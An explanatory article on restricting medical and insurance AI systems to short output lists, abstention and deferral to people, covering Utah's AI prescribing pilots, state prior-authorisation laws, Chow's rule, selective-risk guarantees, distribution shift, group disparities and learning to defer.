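The 95% target is a fairly weak test with only 100 prescriptions. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. All disagreements also count equally, whether the physician would have chosen a slightly stronger cream or would never have given the patient that drug. Utah set higher targets for Legion Health's AI, which only renews prescriptions. PYMNTS reports them as more than 98% agreement on the first 250 renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The lower target for new acne prescriptions may be reasonable, since the drugs are milder and doctors differ more over a first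 choice of treatment than over a renewal. But it makes safety depend more on the list of permitted outputs.

The final stage depends on the list even more. If 5 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions were harmful, a 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviews of side effects would catch some of the rest, but only if the patient notices and reports a problem. Nolla also has a financial incentive to prevent harm, because its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The list could grow during the year-long pilot, since the parties can amend the company's proposal in writing. Each new drug would need its own check against the patients who might receive it.

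Some doctors think the approach sets too low a standard. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said of the earlier renewal pilot that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. But a medical licence lets its holder prescribe thousands of drugs for almost any condition. An AI that chooses among a few creams needs a much narrower examination, which should still be hard within those limits and include questions about when to prescribe nothing.

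### Approve or refer

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they agree to pay for it. Several states now let software approve these requests but require a person to make any refusal. The software's permitted outputs are then "approve" and "send to a reviewer".

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139*, for example, which is due to take effect in January 2027, allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals", but an insurer cannot refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary on the AI's output alone. A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must review and approve the refusal. MACPAC, which advises Congress, recommends a similar approach for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) recommends that the federal government make clear that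 existing rules already require a qualified person to authorise every refusal, including those that automated systems propose.

One-sided authority, where software can make only one of two decisions alone, reduces harm only if mistakes in that decision are the milder ones. In insurance, where the software can approve treatment but not refuse it, they usually are, at least for the patient. A wrong approval costs the insurer money and may expose someone to an unnecessary treatment, though one their doctor requested, while a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without care. In breast screening, software that clears exams alone can miss a cancer, which is the more serious mistake.

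Insurers already use AI more often for approvals than for refusals. A national survey cited in the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* found that about three in four health plans used AI for approvals, while 8–12% used it to support refusals.

Sending a request to a reviewer can cause harm if the reviewer takes weeks. According to the National Law Review, Iowa's law allows software to do the initial review, but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity. Washington's law also covers delay, and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* notes that it requires annual reporting on refusals in which AI played a part. Such reports would help show whether human review changes decisions.

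Requiring a person to make every refusal also doesn't restrict what software can show that person. Under Colorado's wording, software could draft a refusal and a clinician could approve it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raises this problem with a Medicare programme that began in six states in January 2026 and has private companies use AI to assess requests. The government says a clinician must review every refusal, but EFF argues that AI recommendations often influence the reviewer. Texas has a stricter rule. According to the American Medical Association, its 2025 law bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly", which on its face should also stop them from drafting one.

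Even a referral without an explanation gives the reviewer some information. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 50 of which don't meet its criteria. The software approves 800, including 5 of those 50, and sends the other 200 to a reviewer. Of those 200, 45 don't meet the criteria, which is 22.5%, compared with 5% of all requests. The reviewer therefore has good reason to check these requests more carefully, but 155 of the 200 patients should still get their treatment.

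These state limits may not last. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a Trump administration proposal for federal policy that would override many state AI laws.

### What a label hides

A drawback of a short list is that very different cases can get the same label. Suppose a system scores patients for a disease and labels them "positive" if they score 0.5 or more and "negative" otherwise. Suppose also that its scores are calibrated, so 51% of patients with a score of 0.51 have the disease. Four patients score 0.01, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.99. The middle two have nearly the same risk but get opposite labels, while the patient at 0.51 gets the same label as the one at 0.99, who almost certainly has the disease. Someone who sees only the labels can work out only the average risk for each pair, which is 75% for the positive pair and 25% for the negative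 pair. The labels discard 48% of the variance in risk among the four patients.

A label also builds in a judgement about which errors matter more. If a missed case is as bad as $w$ false alarms, and $p$ is the probability of disease, then acting on the case is better when

$$p\,w > 1-p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{1}{1+w}$$

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if $w = 1$. If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold should be 0.1. For the patient at 0.49, the expected harm of a negative label is then equal to $0.49 \times 9 = 4.41$ false alarms, against 0.51 for a positive one. A doctor who sees only the word "negative" cannot correct for this, because scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both get that label.

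Adding a middle category helps with borderline cases, but the label can still influence the decision. From 2015 until 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green before officials decided them. Formally, the tool only sorted applications, so the worst direct harm was a slower or more demanding review. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity that challenged the tool in court with the legal group Foxglove, argued that the ratings also influenced the decisions. Applicants rated red faced closer scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. The ratings were based partly on nationality, and the charity said that past refusals fed into later risk ratings for the same nationalities, making the ratings partly self-fulfilling.

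The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court had ruled, without accepting the allegations. A higher refusal rate among red cases doesn't by itself prove that the colour swayed anyone, because a tool that worked well would also give red ratings to weaker applications. To separate the two effects, someone would have to show officials similar applications with different colours. But the Home Office could have avoided the risk of swaying officials by using the ratings to allocate work and hiding them from those who made the decisions, much as the Aberdeen study hid Mia's opinion from the ordinary readers.

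### Scores and prediction sets

A system can instead show its score, so that a doctor can tell 0.51 from 0.99 and each clinic can set a threshold that fits its own patients and its own view of $w$. This works only if the scores are calibrated for that clinic, and doctors may trust a precise-looking 0.37 more than they should. Scores also make it easier to use the system in a role that nobody has tested. For example, a clinic could close every case below 0.05, turning a referral tool into a rule-out tool, which it could not do if it saw only IDx-DR's three outputs.

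A prediction set is another alternative: the system lists every label that it cannot confidently exclude. In the standard method, conformal prediction, the developer takes cases with known answers that the model did not train on, say 999 of them. For each case, the developer computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, sorts these numbers and takes the 900th smallest as a cutoff, $q$. For a new case $x$, the system outputs

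$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1-\hat{p}(y \mid x) \le q\,\}$$

where $\hat{p}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$. If new cases come from the same population as the 999, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. With a cutoff of 0.6, the system includes any label that has a probability of at least 0.4. The patients at 0.49 and 0.51 both get "diseased or healthy", while the one at 0.99 gets "diseased". Similar cases now get the same output, and the doubtful ones no longer look certain.

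The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, which is dangerous when a disease is rare. If 1% of people have the disease, a program that calls everyone healthy meets the guarantee without finding anyone who is sick. The developer can fix this by calculating separate cutoffs for sick and healthy cases, so that the guarantee holds for each group, but this requires enough confirmed cases of the disease to set the cutoff.

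Prediction sets also lengthen the output list. Two labels give three non-empty sets, and five give 31. Each set needs a safe instruction for the person who receives it. Autonomous software cannot act on the output "diseased or healthy", so these cases need a person with time to examine the patient.

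## How much safer is a system that may decline to answer?

A system that may abstain makes fewer errors itself, but someone still has to decide the cases it declines. Patients are safer overall only if that person does better on those cases than the system would have. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 cases and sorts them into three bands by confidence score.

| Confidence | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
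|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| Medium | 250 | 8% | 20 |
| Low | 150 | 30% | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.7% | 77 |

If the classifier abstains on the low band, it makes 32 errors on 850 cases, and its error rate falls from 7.7% to about 3.8%. Its developer could truthfully report that abstention halves the error rate. But the other 150 people still need a decision. If human readers err on 20% of them, they add 30 errors, and the total falls from 77 to 62. If the readers err on 36%, they add 54 errors, and the total rises to 86, nine more than if the classifier had answered every case. Abstention reduces total errors only if the readers err on fewer than 30% of these cases, which is the classifier's own error rate on them. Readers could well do worse than that, since a blurred image is hard for anyone to read.

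### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain in papers from 1957 and 1970, the first of them on character recognition. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1. For a case $x$, let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the likeliest class. The best available answer is that class, and it is wrong with probability $1-p_{\max}(x)$, which is therefore the expected cost of answering. Abstaining is cheaper when

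$$1-p_{\max}(x) > d, \quad \text{that is, when } p_{\max}(x) < 1-d$$

This rule has the lowest possible average loss because it picks the option with the lower expected loss in every case. If $d = 0.1$, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% sure. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a classifier should never abstain if $d$ is 0.5 or more.

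In the 1,000-case example, $d$ depends on how often the human readers err. If they err on 20% of the low band, $d$ is 0.2, or somewhat more if their time counts too. Answering a low-band case has an expected loss of 0.3, so the classifier should abstain. If the readers err on 36%, $d$ is 0.36 and the classifier should answer every case. Chow's rule uses one value of $d$ for all cases, whereas deferral allows for a recipient who is better at some cases than at others.

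The rule extends to errors that are not equally bad. Suppose again that a missed case is as bad as $w$ false alarms, and measure $d$ in false alarms too. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, a negative answer has an expected cost of $wp$ and a positive one costs $1-p$. The classifier should abstain when both are greater than $d$:

$$\frac{d}{w} < p < 1-d$$

With $w = 9$ and $d = 0.2$, the system should call patients negative below a risk of 2.2% and positive above 80%, and decline to answer for everyone in between. If its developer treated the two errors as equal, it would call patients negative up to a risk of 20%.

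Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, credit Chow with showing that the probability of the most likely class is the best score for deciding when to answer, if the probabilities are calibrated. They point out that calibration is much harder when a model writes free text, such as image captions, because there is no limit to the possible answers and two different captions can both be right. Restricting a system to a short list of outputs therefore makes it easier to know when to abstain and also limits the harm from a wrong answer.

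The rule also needs a value for the cost $d$. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) notes that such costs are often hard to set, for example when a car's autopilot hands control back to the driver. The paper suggests choosing an acceptable error rate instead, then answering as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

### Coverage and selective risk

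Let $f$ be the classifier, and let $g(x)$ be 1 if it answers case $x$ and 0 if it abstains. Let $\ell$ be the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ are then

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers selective risk if confident answers are right more often. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. In the example, selective risk is 2% at 60% coverage, 3.8% at 85% and 7.7% at 100%.

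The area under the curve measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, and a smaller area means better separation. If errors are spread evenly within each band, the area in the example is 0.028. An uninformative score would leave the risk at 7.7% at any coverage, giving an area of 0.077. A perfect score, which ranked every error below every right answer, would give 0.003.

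The choice of score can greatly affect the error rate, even when the classifier stays the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores with one classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the classifier's highest output probability. The second measured how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When the classifier answered for 60% of the images, it got 10% of those wrong using the first score and more than 20% using the second.

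The area is less useful for choosing a system for a particular clinic, because it averages over coverage levels that the clinic would never use. A clinic with enough staff to read 15% of its cases should compare systems at 85% coverage.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

An observed error rate of 3.8% could partly be luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a threshold with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of test cases. In outline, the developer does the following:

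1. Set the highest acceptable selective risk, $r^*$, and the acceptable chance, $\delta$, that the guarantee is wrong.
2. Take labelled cases that played no part in training and come from the same population as future cases, and sort them by confidence.
3. Try $T$ thresholds. At each one, count the accepted cases, $n$, and the errors among them, $e$.
4. Find the error rate $b$ at which $e$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta/T$:

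$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{T}$$

5. Among the thresholds where $b$ is at most $r^*$, choose the one that accepts the most cases.

Dividing $\delta$ by $T$ is necessary because a developer who tries many thresholds is more likely to find one that looks good by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep $T$ small by repeatedly halving the range they search, so that 5,000 cases need only 13 thresholds. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses a list of thresholds fixed in advance. If none passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

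The calculation is easy when there are no errors. With one threshold and $\delta = 0.05$, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = 0.05$, so

$$b = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in 300 accepted cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. This is also why proving a sensitivity above 99% for rule-out took about 300 sick people. If the developer had tried ten thresholds, the bound would be 1.75%, and lowering it to 1% would take 528 cases without an error.

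The 1,000 cases can also serve as held-out data for testing three thresholds against a target error rate of 5%, with $\delta = 0.05$. The upper bound on the error rate is 3.6% if the classifier answers only the high band, 5.4% if it also answers the medium band, and 9.7% if it answers everything. Only the first threshold passes, so the classifier may answer just 600 cases, although its observed error rate on the 850 cases in the high and medium bands was well below the target. With 2,000 held-out cases and the same error rates, the bound at 85% coverage would fall to 4.9% and the second threshold would pass. A developer who wants a guarantee has to give up some coverage or collect more labelled data.

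Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a classifier that was wrong 6.5% of the time. They could guarantee with 99.9% confidence an error rate of at most 1% while answering 78% of cases. The error rate on fresh photographs was 0.92%. On a harder set with 100 kinds of object, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 2% meant answering only 21% of cases.

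### Guarantees on average

Conformal risk control is a related method that offers a weaker guarantee. It keeps the expected loss on a new case below a chosen level $\alpha$, averaged over the held-out samples that the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the standard rule for a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold $\theta$ rises. If $L(\theta)$ is the total loss on the $n$ held-out cases, the developer chooses the lowest threshold at which

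$$\frac{L(\theta)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The 1 added to the total loss allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. For abstention, the loss can be 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. Making the threshold stricter can only remove wrong answers, so it never increases this loss. With $\alpha = 3.5\%$, the rule lets the classifier in the example answer 850 cases, because $(32+1)/1001$ is 3.3%.

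However, this loss counts errors per case received, whereas selective risk counts errors per answer. A system that answered ten of 1,000 cases and got five wrong would have a loss of only 0.5%, although half its answers were wrong.

The standard rule does not work for selective risk, because a stricter threshold can remove right answers and leave the wrong ones, which raises the error rate. Angelopoulos notes that the rule can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases, and proves a guarantee for a simpler method: choose the lowest threshold at which the observed selective risk is at most $\alpha$. The accuracy of the answers is then at least

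$$1-\alpha-\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[M]}{n+1}$$

where $M$ is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which removing a single case can move the threshold. If $\alpha$ is 5%, $n$ is 999 and $M$ averages 2, the guaranteed accuracy is 94.6%. The penalty is small when the score ranks cases well, because one case then has little effect on the threshold.

A system whose error rate is guaranteed only on average can still exceed the limit often. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 values, such as prices, from the text of 800 receipts. Only 49% of the values were right. Gurram aimed to accept values automatically with an error rate of at most 10%, and repeatedly split the receipts at random into halves for calibration and testing. A method with an average guarantee accepted 21.2% of the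 values with an average error rate of 9.5%, but the rate exceeded 10% in about a third of the splits. A method that guaranteed the limit with 90% confidence accepted 17.1% of the values and exceeded the limit in 3% of the splits.

Even the second method wrongly assumed that errors were independent. Values from the same receipt tended to be right or wrong together, which roughly halved the effective number of test cases. When Gurram treated each receipt as a single unit, coverage fell to 6.0%, and the method could accept nothing in nearly half of the splits. Developers of medical AI face the same problem when they test on several images from each patient.

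Gurram also shows that a guarantee can fail when the same values are used both to train the confidence score and to set the threshold. Coverage was high in that case, at 41.6%, but the error rate was 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of the splits. Using separate receipts for each step fixes this, and a better confidence score then raised coverage to about 32% under the average guarantee. Three people checked 149 of the accepted values and found two errors. This was better than the target partly because the automatic marking used for calibration had counted some correct values as wrong.

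### Confident errors

Abstention cannot remove the errors that a model makes with high confidence. In the 1,000-case example, 12 of the 77 errors are in the high band, and they would remain even if the classifier abstained on everything else. Confidence also may not fall when the evidence gets worse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini answered questions about videos, its confidence changed only modestly if it received a third as many frames.

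A poor confidence score reduces the number of cases a system can answer, but it doesn't invalidate a guarantee from held-out data, which counts confident errors along with all the others. If a model is often confidently wrong, the upper bound on its error rate stays high, and the developer has to let it answer fewer cases or give up on the target. If some errors are much worse than others, the developer can give them a higher loss, since conformal risk control isn't limited to counting errors.

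Training can also improve the score. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it or pass it to a stronger model. They used reinforcement learning to reward each correct decision. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model's decisions improved from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, with no loss in its ability to solve the problems. These gains are large, but the model still made many poor decisions in science.

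Neither reply helps the person who gets a confident wrong answer. If a clinic's system answers 50,000 cases a year and is wrong on 1% of them (a selective risk of 1%), it will still make about 500 errors a year, and nothing in the output distinguishes them from the right answers.

### Changed data

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. This assumption fails if a clinic buys a new scanner or starts seeing sicker patients.

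Some changes are visible in the inputs. Suppose the classifier in the example still answers 850 cases, but 300 are now in the high band and 550 in the medium one. It makes 50 errors, and selective risk rises from 3.8% to 5.9%. The clinic can see that the mix of scores has changed, and can correct the threshold by giving more weight to held-out cases like the new ones. But suppose instead that an early form of a disease that barely shows on X-rays becomes common. The images and scores look the same as before, so the clinic can't detect the change from them. The error rate in the high band rises from 2% to 6%, which raises selective risk from 3.8% to 6.6%.

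In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on software that sorts users' requests by intent, with a target of 90% correct answers. When 30% of the requests were outside the software's scope, only 75.3% of its answers were right. Reweighting the data raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. Reweighting could not help when the right answers changed and the inputs did not. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored accuracy after a 5% change of this kind, but coverage fell by roughly half. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of such changes within 2,000 checks at a severity of 2.5%.

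No method can fully solve this problem because, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds under any change in the data must either assume something about the change or accept that the system will not act on every input. Abstention can make the second option practical, since a system can decline inputs that look unlike its held-out cases and still answer familiar ones. This helps when a new scanner changes the images, but not when a disease leaves them looking the same.

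The operator needs fresh labels to detect hidden changes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often the operator checks it. An ordinary bound becomes unreliable if the operator keeps checking until the result looks good. The operator must still find the correct answers for some accepted cases, which is slow in rule-out, where nobody reads those cases.

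An operator can also decide not to use the system in the new setting. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that a system can meet a guarantee on selective risk alone by abstaining on almost everything, so they also require a minimum level of coverage. To show that a system meets both requirements in a new setting, an operator needs labelled cases from the old setting to estimate errors and unlabelled cases from the new one to estimate coverage. When the researchers tried to move a question-answering system from one set of texts to a set of news articles, their method refused to certify it. The refusal is useful because it comes before anyone relies on the system's answers.

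### Averages that hide groups

Selective risk is an average, so it can fall for patients as a whole while it rises for some of them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this on five sets of images and text, choosing data on which models were known to take shortcuts. One set was chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

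Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group did not always rise. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 20 points. When the task was to identify hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

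To explain this, Jones and colleagues define a model's margin on a case as its confidence if it is right, and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. They proved that if the margins in a group follow a common type of symmetric distribution, which includes the bell curve, abstention raises accuracy in groups where the model starts above 50% and lowers it where the model starts below 50%. For example, in a group whose margins follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is right on 40% of cases if it answers them all. If it answers only when its confidence is above 1, it is right on 32% of the cases it answers, because high confidence in this group is a sign that the model has taken the shortcut.

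The experiments used models that are now old, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the model. Because Jones and colleagues picked data with known shortcuts, their results show that abstention can widen gaps between groups, but not how often it does. They also found a partial remedy: when they trained the model to do as well as possible on its worst group, abstention improved accuracy in every group. This training requires data with group labels, which developers often lack.

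Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that passing uncertain cases to people is "far from a neutral fix", because models tend to be less certain about groups that are under-represented in their data. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how students will answer questions and that abstained 20% of the time overall. The abstention rate varied little by gender (19–22%), but rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. Whether frequent abstention harms a group depends on what happens after the model abstains. Patients may be better off if a good radiologist reads their scans promptly, and worse off if the scans wait for weeks.

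### Guarantees for each group

Developers can try to address hidden gaps by setting a threshold for each group and guaranteeing its selective risk separately. Researchers had several ways of doing this by 2026, but the guarantees need a lot of data. Priye and colleagues calculated how much data is needed to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, allowing a 5% chance that any of the guarantees is wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, a developer needs 179 accepted cases to have an 80% chance of certifying a single group. With fifty groups, the developer needs 450 accepted cases from each, or 22,500 in total.

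The number of accepted cases needed rises much faster as the true error rate approaches the target. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 accepted cases. The requirement is hardest to meet for small groups. To get 450 accepted cases from a group that makes up 1% of patients, a hospital that samples patients at random needs at least 45,000 held-out cases. It could deliberately collect more from that group, but this takes time and money, and may be impossible for a rare condition.

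Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, reduce the problem by arranging groups in a hierarchy. They tested this on school science questions grouped by difficulty. Their method first tries the threshold for a question's own difficulty level. If that level has no certified threshold, or the question fails it, the method tries the threshold for all questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of difficulty changed. In the main test, where the mix stayed the same, a single threshold exceeded the limit in about one trial in ten. The hierarchy never exceeded it in 500 trials with either of the two more accurate models, though by the rule of three the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The share of questions answered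 fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for one of these models and from 69.5% to 47.5% for the other.

Developers can recover some coverage by merging groups, but a merged group may combine people who must be considered separately under the law or as a matter of basic fairness. In one of Priye and colleagues' tests on user requests, allowing merges only within the same topic reduced coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points. They advise developers to keep separate any groups that matter for law or fairness, or to decide in advance which merges are acceptable.

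Separate thresholds can sometimes increase coverage. Gurram divided the receipt values into three groups according to how clearly each value matched a place in the receipt's text. With a guarantee for each group, the system could accept 17.1% of the values, compared with at most 9.8% under a single threshold. Grouping helped because the confidence score was weak and error rates differed widely between groups. A single threshold did better with a stronger score or on easier documents.

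A guarantee for each group covers only the groups someone has named. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used algorithms to search medical images for subgroups on which models did badly. The gaps between these subgroups were significantly larger than those between ordinary demographic groups, so a system could meet its target for every age group and both sexes and still fail patients whose scans share some feature. A hospital that discovers such a subgroup can add it to the list, but it needs new labelled cases to certify the system for that subgroup, because the guarantees hold only if the developer chooses the groups before drawing the test data.

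## How does a system decide which cases to pass to a person?

To defer well, a system must compare its own chance of being wrong on a case with that of the person who would receive it. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a model to make this comparison from records of past decisions. They called the method learning to defer.

### The deferral rule

For a case $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $f(x)$ be the model's answer and $m$ the person's. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. The share of cases that the model and person together get wrong is then

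$$L(f,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\} + r(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if all errors are equally bad, the best system defers when

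$$P(m=y \mid x) > \max_k P(y=k \mid x)$$

The system passes a case to a person when the person is more likely than the model to be right. If the person is equally reliable on every case, this is the same as Chow's rule.

Suppose a hospital's model handles three kinds of scan. We can compare the deferral rule with an abstention rule that passes a scan to a person whenever the model is less than 80% sure.

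| Scan | Model's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Deferral rule | Abstention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.80 | Model answers | Model answers |
| Unusual | 0.60 | 0.85 | Doctor decides | Doctor decides |
| Blurred | 0.55 | 0.50 | Model answers | Doctor decides |

With 100 scans of each kind, the model alone would make 95 errors and the doctor alone 85. The abstention rule reduces the total to 75, and the deferral rule reduces it to 70. The two rules differ only on the blurred scans, where the doctor does slightly worse than the model.

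The comparison changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose that on a certain kind of scan the model makes 10 errors per 100, all missed cancers, and the doctor makes 15, all false alarms. If a missed cancer is as bad as nine false alarms, the model's errors do as much harm as 90 false alarms, so the system should defer to the doctor even though the model is right more often. To account for the doctor's time, Mozannar and Sontag allow a penalty $c$ for each deferral, so that the system defers only if the doctor's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than $c$. With a penalty of 0.3, the system would leave even the unusual scans to the model, because the doctor's advantage on them is only 0.25.

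### Cases on which both are weak

The deferral rule leaves the blurred scans to the model, which gets 45% of them wrong. These scans account for 45 of the 70 remaining errors. The error rate among the cases the model answers is 27.5%, compared with 10% under the abstention rule. Showing that deferral minimises total errors therefore doesn't show that the model's answers are safe to act on.

Madras and colleagues argue that a model should decide a case it is likely to get wrong if the person would be even less accurate. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is worse at it. They are right if the only options are the model's answer and the doctor's immediate answer, but a doctor can often repeat the scan or order a biopsy first. The estimate of the doctor's accuracy should therefore cover everything the doctor would do after receiving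 the case, which records of readings from a single image may not show.

A third option, such as repeating the scan, can help when the model and the doctor are both unreliable. Suppose a repeat scan counts as 0.2 errors and lets the doctor get 85% of the blurred cases right. The expected total is $0.2+0.15=0.35$ errors per case, compared with 0.45 for the model's answer, so the system should request a repeat. IDx-DR's insufficient-quality output serves a similar purpose. A hospital could also forbid the model to answer alone when its confidence is below 80%, even if the doctor is less accurate. In the example, this rule adds five errors in 300 scans if the doctor has only the blurred image, but it gives the doctor the chance to look for better evidence.

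### Why training needs a substitute loss

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how slight changes to the network's internal numbers would affect the loss, then adjusts them slightly to lower it. This doesn't work with $L$, because $L$ counts errors, and a slight adjustment usually leaves every answer and deferral unchanged, so the count stays the same. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call minimising $L$ directly intractable for most kinds of model.

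Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, which is a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. The network gives each class, and deferral, a positive weight $q$, and the weights add up to 1. The loss on a training case is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term gets smaller as the network puts more weight on the correct class. The second applies only if the person was right, and gets smaller as the network puts more weight on deferral.

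A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it perfectly also minimises the loss that it replaces. Here the best possible weights are

$$q_k = \frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{P(m=y\mid x)}{1+P(m=y\mid x)}$$

All the weights have the same denominator, so deferral gets the largest weight exactly when the person is more likely than the system to be right. In an example with two possible diagnoses, an unusual scan gives the diagnoses weights of 0.32 and 0.22 and deferral a weight of 0.46, so the system defers. A blurred scan gives the diagnoses 0.37 and 0.30 and deferral 0.33, so the system gives the more likely diagnosis.

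Training with an inconsistent surrogate loss can produce a system that never defers. This happened when Mozannar and Sontag tried an extension of Madras and colleagues' loss on small photographs. The classifier's loss on the training images went to zero while the person's stayed constant, so deferring did not reduce the overall loss.

Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes that the network can represent any function. Mao and colleagues discuss a further property: if some model of the kind being trained could avoid all errors, minimising the surrogate finds such a model. Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property. Mao and colleagues constructed losses that have it for several experts, under mild conditions. Models can rarely avoid all errors on real diagnostic data, so neither property is enough to predict how well a system trained on a few thousand patients will do.

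### Training together or adding a rule later

A developer can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, or add a rule to a finished classifier. Mozannar and Sontag show why training them together can help. In one example, a simple model can separate sick patients from healthy ones only with a straight line. This works well for the smaller of two groups of patients, but no straight line works for the larger group, about which the doctor is always right. A model trained alone is fitted to all the patients and may do badly on both groups. A model trained with the deferral rule can be fitted to the smaller group, leaving the larger one to the doctor.

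In 200 simulations of a similar problem, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but only when a modified loss made the classifier ignore every training case the person had got right. With the standard loss, joint training did no better. On photographs, joint training helped most when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated person who knew five of the ten classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. With the full training set, the gain averaged about one point.

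Training a model together with its deferral rule makes it more dangerous to fall back on the model when no person is available. A model that has learned to leave certain patients to a doctor may be very poor at judging them. A classifier that was trained first and given a deferral rule afterward has at least learned to handle every kind of case.

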